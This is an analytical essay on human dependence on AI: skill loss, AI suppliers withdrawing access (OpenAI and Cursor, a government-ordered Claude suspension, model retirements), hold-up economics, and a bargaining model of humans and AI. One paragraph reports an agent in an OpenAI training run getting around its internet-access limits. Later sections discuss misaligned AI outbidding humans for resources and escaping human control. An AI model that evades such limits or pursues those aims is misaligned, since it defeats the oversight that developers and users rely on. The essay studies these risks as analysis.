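Many adults can no longer do long division on paper, and few suffer for it. Perhaps students should likewise skip other skills that machines perform well and learn something more useful. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that is mostly pessimistic about AI, describes a version of this case made by the philosopher Andy Clark. He argues that humans have always thought with the help of tools. In the board game Go, for instance, human players became more inventive after AI introduced new strategies.

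The reply is convincing for mental arithmetic because losing that skill has little effect on a person's outside option. A calculator is cheap, is almost never wrong, and keeps working if its maker goes out of business. Someone who cannot do long division can still notice a badly wrong answer if they understand roughly how large it should be.

It also applies to some parts of programming. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct errors in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, with a web search or an AI query. They expect remembering syntax to become less important than designing a whole system.

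The reply is weaker for skills that teach something else along the way. In the model Contractor and Reyes use to explain their results, writing an essay produces both the essay and knowledge of its subject. A student who has AI write the essay doesn't learn what writing it would have taught. Even if nobody needed to write essays any more, students would need another way to learn to organise evidence and notice gaps in an argument.

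*Cognitive Debt* objects that language models take over open-ended reasoning and analysis, which are much broader than arithmetic. This makes it less certain that people will move on to something more useful. A student who no longer has to do long division can spend the time on algebra, but AI can do the algebra too. In the two-skill simulation by Park and colleagues, people likewise stayed capable only while there was something the AI could not do.

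### Whether people can stop learning to check the AI

Applying the same reply to checking is risky, because people rely on checking when they hand over other skills. Shen and Tamkin say that to check AI-written code, a programmer needs to read it, find faults in it, and understand the ideas behind the library well enough to judge its design. Their quiz tested all three skills, and the AI group did worse on each, with the largest gap in finding faults and the smallest in reading code.

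The largest gap may have come from practice with errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors involved Trio concepts on the quiz. Working through them took time but also gave programmers practice in debugging.

Suppose an AI writes a program to add up a hospital's records, but the program silently skips any record with a missing date. It still runs and prints a total. Someone who has dealt with missing dates before may think to test for them, while someone who has always had AI fix such problems may see nothing wrong.

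Some answers are easy to check without the skill needed to produce them. A student who cannot solve 3x + 7 = 22 can put 5 in place of x and see that it works. A programmer can run code on examples with known results, but has to know which examples might expose a fault. There is no simple test like this for an essay or the design of a large system.

A second AI can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but systems that learned from similar material may miss the same ones. When the two disagree, someone has to decide which is right. People can therefore stop learning to check a kind of work only if they have a reliable test that does not require the skill. As with other checking that benefits everyone, individuals may have too little reason to learn it themselves.

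Beginners may find it especially hard to learn this skill from the AI. Autor and colleagues, whom Contractor and Reyes cite, found that a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. This may be because the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise what was good in the drafts.

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had to ask a chatbot for help, and some learned while working out what to ask. Coding agents can complete a task with much less involvement from the user, so Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chatbot did, although they did not test this.

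### Where future experts come from

If beginners stop learning a skill, or firms stop hiring beginners, a profession will eventually have fewer experts. *Cognitive Debt* calls this the "missing ladder rung". It cites a 27.5 per cent fall in the employment of US computer programmers since 2023 and a 46 per cent fall in graduate technology jobs in the UK in 2024. Neither figure shows how much of the fall AI caused, since employers also cut jobs for other reasons.

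If fewer newcomers learned a skill, the number of experts would not fall until years later. Suppose a profession takes in 1,000 people a year, each works for 30 years, and becoming an expert takes ten. The profession has 20,000 experts. If only 500 newcomers a year learn the skill from now on, the number of experts does not change for ten years, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time has already started. It then falls by 500 a year and reaches 15,000 20 years from now.

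A profession gets half as many new experts whether firms hire half as many beginners or hire as many as before and half of them never learn. In the second case, the problem would not show up in employment figures because the profession stays the same size. If the profession waited for a shortage before training more people, it would need another ten years to produce its next experts and would have fewer people to teach them.

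## Cursor and OpenAI: when the supplier can withdraw

A shortage of experts matters less while AI can do their work, but the companies that run most AI models can stop serving a customer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop serving Cursor, a tool for writing and editing code with AI models from several companies. OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and dropped the plan three weeks later, so the case is better evidence of how customers prepare for a cutoff than of how they cope with one.

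### Why OpenAI gave notice

Cursor became popular partly because it favoured no supplier, as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) explains. It lost that neutrality in August, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Cursor's new owner therefore competed with two companies whose models Cursor offered.

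On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited two precedents: after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. His admission concerned distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. OpenAI also said it had to make sure that customers followed its terms when using its forthcoming model, Astra.

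The contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and proposed 12 November as the end date. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones.

OpenAI also stood to gain from leaving. The analyst firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Distrust and competition are hard to tell apart as motives because either would explain most of what OpenAI did. For example, OpenAI let programmers keep using its models inside Cursor if they bought access from OpenAI directly. That gave OpenAI a contract with each programmer, so it no longer had to trust SpaceX, but also a direct relationship with Cursor's customers. The cancellation window may have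 mattered too. OpenAI would have lost a right to leave if it had let the window pass, so it had a reason to give notice even if it hoped to negotiate.

### How much of Cursor relied on OpenAI

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, he did not expect the change to affect most users much. Cursor had an interest in playing down the loss, and the figure does not show how the traffic was spread across users. If every user sent one request in twenty to OpenAI, hardly anyone would have had to change how they worked, but if one user in twenty sent everything there, those users would have had to move completely.

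Truell added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". In many countries, the law requires infrastructure companies, such as electricity suppliers, to serve anyone who pays. Cursor had no such protection, and its contract allowed OpenAI to withdraw for exactly this reason.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes three options for users. They could enter their own OpenAI access key, which would work for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete, background agents or several other features. They would pay OpenAI separately for this, since a ChatGPT subscription does not cover it. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, or choose another model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of Cursor's own.

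Before OpenAI gave notice, Cursor was already reducing its reliance on outside suppliers by developing its own models. It had built one of them, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By June, Cursor and SpaceX had also spent several months training a new model together.

Competition between suppliers also helped. Anthropic sells a rival coding tool, yet it responded to OpenAI's notice by promising more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic could win any customer that OpenAI gave up. It may also have wanted to stay on good terms with SpaceX, which, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, it pays $1.25 billion a month to use data centres.

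### The December agreement

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Cursor therefore never had to replace OpenAI's existing models, but its users apparently had to wait for the December agreement to get Astra through Cursor's own service.

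According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how the models and their output can be used, which fits OpenAI's stated worry about distillation. The companies have not published the details of these protections or the financial terms. Clubic repeats two guesses from the news site TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion. The reversal is consistent with both a real concern about contracts that the two sides resolved and a commercial dispute that both found too expensive.

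### Two interruptions with other causes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that the government feared certain prompts could make the model useful for cyberattacks. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* explains that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had no quick way to check the nationality of millions of users. Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July, which news reports count as 18 or 19 days. The order did not cover older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, so users could return to those or go to another company. Few users had probably come to depend on Fable 5 in the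 three days they had it. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to improve how it detects risks, cooperate on the release of new models and report malicious activity.

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could include use by customers, but press reports described a pause in training. If those reports were right, mainly OpenAI's own researchers lost access, and customers at most waited longer for new models. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December, so any such delay was short.

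Customers can do less about a withdrawal made for legal or safety reasons than about one made for advantage. Cursor could negotiate with OpenAI, and other suppliers had a reason to take OpenAI's place. Anthropic's customers had nothing to offer the Department of Commerce, and Anthropic could not have kept serving its foreign customers however much they paid. A pause for safety may also protect the people who lose the service, while a supplier that withdraws for advantage benefits from their loss.

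Fable 5 users faced a commercial restriction soon after the legal one ended. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reports that subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on the model until 7 July, after which they would have to pay for each use. Anthropic moved the date to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). An Anthropic engineer said that the company planned to return Fable 5 to its standard plans when "capacity allows". If computing capacity was the real limit, Anthropic was rationing the model more than trying to exploit users, but no government had required this second restriction.

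Users may also have got back a weaker service. A new filter blocked requests that looked dangerous, and Anthropic warned that it would sometimes block harmless coding work. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that when a group called BridgeMind reran its tests, the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The group blamed the filter for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these results.

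### Switching costs and prices

Suppliers also withdraw models routinely. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models would stop working on 11 December 2026 for programs that call them (TecAdmin, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, 2026). A program that still calls one of these models after that date gets an error message. For most programs, changing the model's name is enough, but some settings differ between the old and new models. A customer who has trained a specialised version of a retiring model loses that version on the same day.

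Switching to another model is harder than changing the model name. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a programmer's prompts, project rules, tools, tests and stored memory may all work only with one provider's model on one platform. The customer also has to check whether the new model does the job as well as the old one.

Prices can change a great deal too. Suppose a firm uses GPT-5 mini to sort documents. Each month it sends the model a billion tokens (pieces of words) and receives 100 million in return. At the prices TecAdmin lists, its monthly bill would be:

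| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI is retiring | $0.25 / $2.00 | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement | $1.00 / $5.00 | $1,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model | $0.10 / $0.50 | $150 |

The bill either more than triples or falls by two thirds, depending on whether Luna is good enough, and the firm has to test Luna to find out.

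Competition only partly limits such price rises. Suppose Luna is not good enough, but another company's model would do the same work for $1,000 a month, $500 less than Terra. If rewriting and retesting everything costs $6,000, the firm would need a year to recover that money, so it might reasonably stay with OpenAI. A firm that keeps its prompts and tests in a form that works with several models would spend less on moving and could leave sooner.

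Customers who switch suppliers still face model retirements. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists dates at Anthropic and Google as well. Google automatically redirects requests for two of its retired models to newer ones. Customers' programs keep running, but the answers, speed and price all change, and inattentive customers may not notice.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

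A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep it for as long as it likes. But the model is usually less capable, and the firm has to provide the computing power itself.

In September 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed model by a clear but moderate margin. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A firm cannot judge from this gap of about 12 points whether the open model can do its particular work. An open model may sort documents well but fail at the hardest programming tasks. A firm that never updates its copy will also fall further behind competitors that use newer models.

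Governments can restrict open-weight models even though developers cannot recall them. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* describes a report by two US House committees on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Cursor told the committees that it would consider phasing out Chinese open-weight models, including the one Composer 2 is built on. The report recommends banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. It also concludes that the United States has no open model with the price and performance that the market needs. Under such a ban, a firm's copies of Chinese models would still run, but the firm could not use them for federal contracts and would have few good replacements.

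### If every supplier fails at once

Having several suppliers protects a customer well against separate failures but poorly against failures with a common cause. Suppose a firm can use any of three suppliers, and each is unavailable on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If a common cause also stops all three on one day in a thousand, the firm loses them all about once in three years, and adding a fourth supplier exposed to the same cause would not help. Rising carbon dioxide may be a common cause of this kind for the microbes that *Prochlorococcus* relies on.

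A government order could be such a cause. Anthropic objected that the standard behind the Fable 5 order would halt every provider of the most advanced models (Pygas, 2026, *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*). Anthropic had an interest in making the order look unreasonable, and the government did not apply it to other companies. But the rivals that protected Cursor's users could not have helped if the order had covered them too.

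Suppliers may also be less independent than they appear. Customers could get Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, but all four offered the same model, and it had to be restored on each of them after the suspension. If Anthropic does rent data centres from SpaceX on the reported scale, a failure there could affect both Claude and Grok, so a firm that uses one as the backup for the other would have less protection than it thinks.

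None of these interruptions tested whether people can do the work without AI, as they would have to if all suppliers failed. A programmer who moved from GPT to Claude could carry on without writing a line unaided, so easy switching can hide a loss of skill for years. A firm could find out how it would cope by turning off every AI tool for a day, including its open-weight backup, and seeing which urgent jobs its staff can still finish.

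## When a dependent partner can be exploited

When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, other suppliers were ready to replace OpenAI. A customer without that choice might have had to accept a higher price or worse service. To exploit a customer this way, a supplier must be able to cut off that particular customer, and the customer must also have poor alternatives. *Prochlorococcus* has almost no alternative at the sunlit surface, but *Alteromonas* cannot withhold cleaner water from it. An electricity company can cut off a household, but the threat matters little if the household has enough solar panels and batteries. The risk is greatest when the customer's alternatives get worse after the relationship begins, because the supplier can then worsen terms that were attractive at the start.

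### Hold-up

Economists call this problem hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) examined it for firms that invest in assets worth much more in one relationship than anywhere else. The amount at risk is the quasi-rent, which *A Study in Property Rights* defines as the difference between an asset's value in its main use and its salvage value. Suppose a machine earns $100,000 a year making parts for one customer and could earn $30,000 making anything else. The quasi-rent is $70,000, so once the owner has bought the machine, the customer can cut its payments by almost that much before the owner would do better to leave.

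The standard example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* explains that Fisher Body had to buy stamping machines and dies that were highly specific to General Motors, which could then have threatened to buy less. The paper interprets the long-term exclusive contract the companies signed in 1919 as protection against this kind of hold-up. Merging the firms is another form of protection. Cursor did something similar on a smaller scale when it developed its own models.

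Benjamin Klein, one of the three economists, later argued that even far-sighted firms deliberately leave gaps in the contracts that protect them, because covering every possibility would cost more than it is worth. *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (Peter Klein, 2009) summarises his explanation.

People can become committed to relying on AI when they stop investing in their own abilities. Suppose a translation agency spends $80,000 a year on keeping its staff able to translate without AI, and an AI company offers to do the translation for $30,000 a year. The agency accepts, and its staff lose the skill. Retraining them would now cost $100,000 on top of the $80,000 a year, so working without AI for five years would cost $500,000, or $100,000 a year. If the AI company raises its price to $95,000 a year for those five years, paying it is still cheaper than retraining, even though the agency would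 spend $15,000 a year more than it did before it used AI.

The agency may still gain overall if prices stayed low for long enough. The price rise also succeeds only if no rival offers the service for less.

### How legumes discipline their bacteria

The ability to withhold something can also keep a partner useful. Peas, soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small lumps on their roots called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen for the plant, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why strains that save this energy by fixing no nitrogen could spread. Plants pick up rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them, so the bacteria's success is not tied to that of one plant and its offspring. A plant also usually houses several strains, so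 one that fixes no nitrogen can live off a plant that the others supply with it.

*Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes two possible defences for legumes. In partner choice, the plant forms nodules mainly with certain strains. In sanctions, it gives less to nodules that perform badly after they have formed. Partner choice is unreliable by itself because, as *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* explains, bacteria that fix no nitrogen can acquire the genes for the signals that let them in, and mutation can turn a good partner into a bad one. The models in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues, 2002) suggest that selection favours substantial nitrogen fixation only when plants treat productive nodules better.

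Experiments on soybeans show that plants sanction bacteria that fix little nitrogen. Researchers replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen, so the bacteria had almost no nitrogen to fix. The reproductive success of these bacteria fell by about half, although without sanctions the energy they saved should have let them reproduce more. Within two days there was less oxygen inside their nodules, which suggests that the plant had restricted the supply. The researchers estimated that the bacteria still had enough nitrogen for their own growth, so a nitrogen shortage probably does not explain the decline.

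A plant's treatment of a strain also depends on the alternatives. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, tested a strain that fixed nitrogen at about 30 per cent of the normal rate. Its nodules contained significantly fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant's other strain was normal than when it fixed nothing. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports a similar effect in peas. In plants with both a good and a useless strain, the good nodules were 35 per cent larger and the useless ones 20 per cent smaller than in plants with only one strain.

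Peas impose these sanctions by withholding resources from a whole nodule, and they cannot target individual bacteria inside it. Underwood and colleagues found that when two strains shared a nodule, the plant treated both alike.

People are in the plant's position when they can move their money to a better AI service or, as in Lo and Zhao's model, withhold repair from AI systems that do not help them. An AI company is in that position when it can close the accounts of customers who have no alternative. Pressure from a stronger partner does not always leave the weaker one worse off overall. Underwood and colleagues note that clover can increase the number of rhizobia in the soil, so the bacteria can gain from legumes despite the sanctions.

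### A bargaining model of humans and AI

Aydin Mohseni compares what humans would get from AI with what they had before it in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. His model treats humanity as one party and AI systems as another, and it assumes that AI behaves as if it had goals. The two parties divide one unit of resources. The example below uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
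|---|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that humans get | Set by the bargain |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI) | 5 |
| x̄ | Sustaining share: what humans need to keep up the work AI depends on | 0.1 |
| θ | AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that remains without human help | 0.5 |
| δ | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails | 0.2 or 0.5 |
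| p | AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | Close to 1 |
| α | AI's alignment: the weight it gives to the human payoff | 0 |

The human payoff is

uH(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

The pre-AI baseline is a payoff of 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632, because humans then had all the resources and s was 1. With s at 5, humans reach the same payoff with a fifth of the resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

AI's output is κ(1 − x) if humans get at least the sustaining share and θκ(1 − x) if they get less, where κ is its capability. AI's payoff combines this output with the human payoff:

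uA(x) = (1 − α) × output + α × uH(x)

With α at zero, AI gives humans resources only in return for what they supply.

If bargaining fails, humans get dH = (1 − δ) × 0.632, which is their outside option. AI keeps all the resources but has no human help, so with α at zero it gets dA = θκ. The agreement is the value of x that maximises

(uH − dH)^(1−p) × (uA − dA)^p

among the shares that both sides would accept. The higher p is, the more the agreement favours AI. Bargaining power stands for advantages such as patience and speed.

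Proposition 1 gives the condition for a bargain that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. An AI with no care for humans gets κ(1 − x) if it cooperates and κθ if it does not, so it gains only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans have to get more than 0.2 to beat their baseline, and at least the sustaining share. Writing xh for the 0.2, the condition is

θ < 1 − max(x̄, xh)

In the example, θ is 0.5, which is below the limit of 0.8, so any share between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both sides. AI's capability doesn't affect this result because it multiplies both of AI's payoffs. A far more capable AI would still gain from giving humans a share in return for their help if it lost half of its productivity without that help.

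Even so, humans may get little under Proposition 2. As p approaches 1, their payoff approaches the larger of their outside option and the payoff from the sustaining share, 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. If δ is 0.2, the outside option is 0.8 × 0.632 = 0.506, so humans get 0.506. If δ is 0.5, the outside option is 0.316, so humans get 0.393. In the second case, AI gives humans more than the minimum they would accept, because giving them less than the sustaining share would halve its productivity.

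Solving the same example with equal bargaining power gives much better results for humans:

| AI's bargaining power | Human payoff, δ = 0.2 | Human payoff, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to humans' (p = 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Nearly total (p close to 1) | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Both payoffs in the top row are above the baseline of 0.632, and both in the bottom row are below it. AI depends on humans equally in all four cases, so its dependence makes a good bargain for humans possible but doesn't ensure one.

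Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. In 62.3 per cent of them, a bargain that beat both baselines was possible without alignment, but the parties reached one in only 36.8 per cent. The difference is due to AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

### Outside option and pre-AI baseline

At a payoff of 0.506, humans are worse off than before AI, but refusing the bargain would leave them with the same payoff. They need AI without having gained from it, as may have happened with the wasp *A. tabida* and its bacteria. The translation agency is in the same position when it pays $95,000 to avoid costs of $100,000.

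In the paper, δ covers losses from fighting or from AI taking land, energy and materials. Mohseni does not count lost skills in δ, but they fit the definition, because people who have forgotten how to work without AI would be worse off after a break than they were before AI existed. If lost skills raised δ from 0.2 to 0.5, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could cut the human payoff from 0.506 to 0.393 without taking anything by force. The pre-AI baseline would stay at 0.632.

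*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* suggests that such a loss could lead to further loss, as in the model by Park and colleagues, but does not measure this in real users. A supplier can also make the dependent partner's alternatives worse, as the acacia does to its ants.

### Who can bargain for a share

Humanity does not usually bargain as one party. Under Proposition 8, if AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its outside option, however much AI needs the input. Suppose two groups can supply it and each would get 0.316 without a deal. If one asks for 0.60, the other can win the deal by asking for 0.59, and they undercut each other until the price reaches 0.316. They could avoid this by bargaining together.

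People therefore have more leverage if they control a chokepoint, something AI needs and cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. But the benefit goes to whoever controls it. Mohseni gives an example in which 5 per cent of people control what AI needs. They stay above their baseline even if AI has no alignment, until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs AI to have an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5.

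That gap depends on two further assumptions: the elite has more bargaining power than everyone else and loses less if bargaining fails. Without them, everyone else would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The 0.81 figure also depends on the units of the two payoffs, so it can't be used as a target for real systems.

### Institutions that needed people

AI can also weaken people's position with their own governments and employers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. A state that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its people and give them political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI did all this work, elections could continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters.

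Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Most people have money because firms need their work, and firms mostly make what people want because people can pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this link to weaken if AI replaces human labour.

The main historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Such states tend to be less accountable, but there are exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a large income that does not depend on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not.

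A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would give the state economic leverage over its citizens, who would no longer have leverage as taxpayers. The income would be excludable and would come from a single supplier.

They also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A model that measures only people's consumption would count relative disempowerment as a gain. Mohseni addresses this in an extension where people also value being able to correct AI.

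Critics question how likely such a decline is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while states and firms still needed people, people would keep much of their leverage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says people may lose influence if their dependence grows and they lose practical ways to challenge or replace AI systems. People who keep those alternatives can delegate a great deal without losing their outside option.

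### Objections to the argument

Competition between AI systems might protect people, as it protected Cursor's users. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs that need human help bid the human share of resources up to 1 − θ. With θ at 0.5, humans would get half and a payoff of 0.918, well above the baseline. With θ at 0.9, they would get a tenth and a payoff of 0.393. Competition gives people the full value of their help but doesn't increase that value. Mohseni adds that several AIs may bargain as one party if they are copies of one model or belong to one developer. Today's AI still depends heavily on people, so competition currently offers much more protection than it would if AI were nearly independent.

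The economics writer Noah Smith makes a related argument from comparative advantage. He argues that even if AI becomes better than humans at every task, there may still be well-paid work for most people, because the amount of AI is limited. It would pay to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to humans. Mohseni accepts that humans would then add something, but replies that they might not add enough. If θ is 0.85, human help accounts for 15 per cent of AI's output, while humans need 20 per cent of the resources to match their baseline. Smith also notes an exception to his argument. If energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI.

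The United States, for example, lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A horse could still pull a plough, but its work was often no longer worth the cost of keeping it.

Perhaps human needs will become so cheap that AI can easily meet them. If AI made resources in human hands 50 times as productive, people would need only 2 per cent of the total to match their baseline. But an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them would still lose output by giving up that 2 per cent. Low cost matters much more if AI cares somewhat. When AI is fully independent and has nearly all the bargaining power, the alignment humans need is

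α = κ / (κ + s/e)

where e is about 2.718. If κ is 100 and s stays at 5, this is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as κ grows. If s grows as fast as κ and the two are equal, it stays at about 0.73. Whether near-perfect alignment is necessary therefore depends on whether AI's use for extra resources grows faster than human needs become cheaper to meet. Mohseni assumes that it does if AI has insatiable goals, and he acknowledges that this assumption could be false.

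AI that does not need people might also leave them alone. If it took nothing from them, δ would be zero and they would keep their baseline, as Mohseni agrees. That reply is weaker for people who have lost skills, because an AI that left them alone would also stop doing the work they could no longer do.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that AI will remain a subservient tool however intelligent it becomes, because humans will set its goals. If he is right, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls the AI, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. A company that raises prices for customers who can no longer work without its service is exploiting them, even if its AI does exactly what the company wants. This version of the argument doesn't depend on AI being independent or disobedient, so it already applies to existing suppliers.

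The economist Robin Hanson puts his hope in law. If AI systems and humans respected the same property rights, people could live on income from what they owned. Mohseni replies that law protects a weak party only if someone can make breaking it costly enough. He adds a term, γ, for the loss that humans could impose on AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what AI could produce with all the resources. Without alignment, humans can stay above their baseline only if

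xh < 1 − θ + γ

With xh at 0.2 and θ at 0.9, γ has to be more than 0.1, or more than 0.2 if AI becomes fully independent. Mohseni assumes that γ falls as AI becomes more capable, because the same penalty then takes a smaller fraction of its output. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on that AI's alignment instead.

This reply is strongest against AI beyond human control. Companies that sell AI today have owners, bank accounts and offices that courts can reach, so a law requiring them to give long notice or serve all paying customers could work. Mohseni recommends securing commitments about future terms while humans still have leverage, for much the same reason that a firm should settle its contract before it buys specialised machines.
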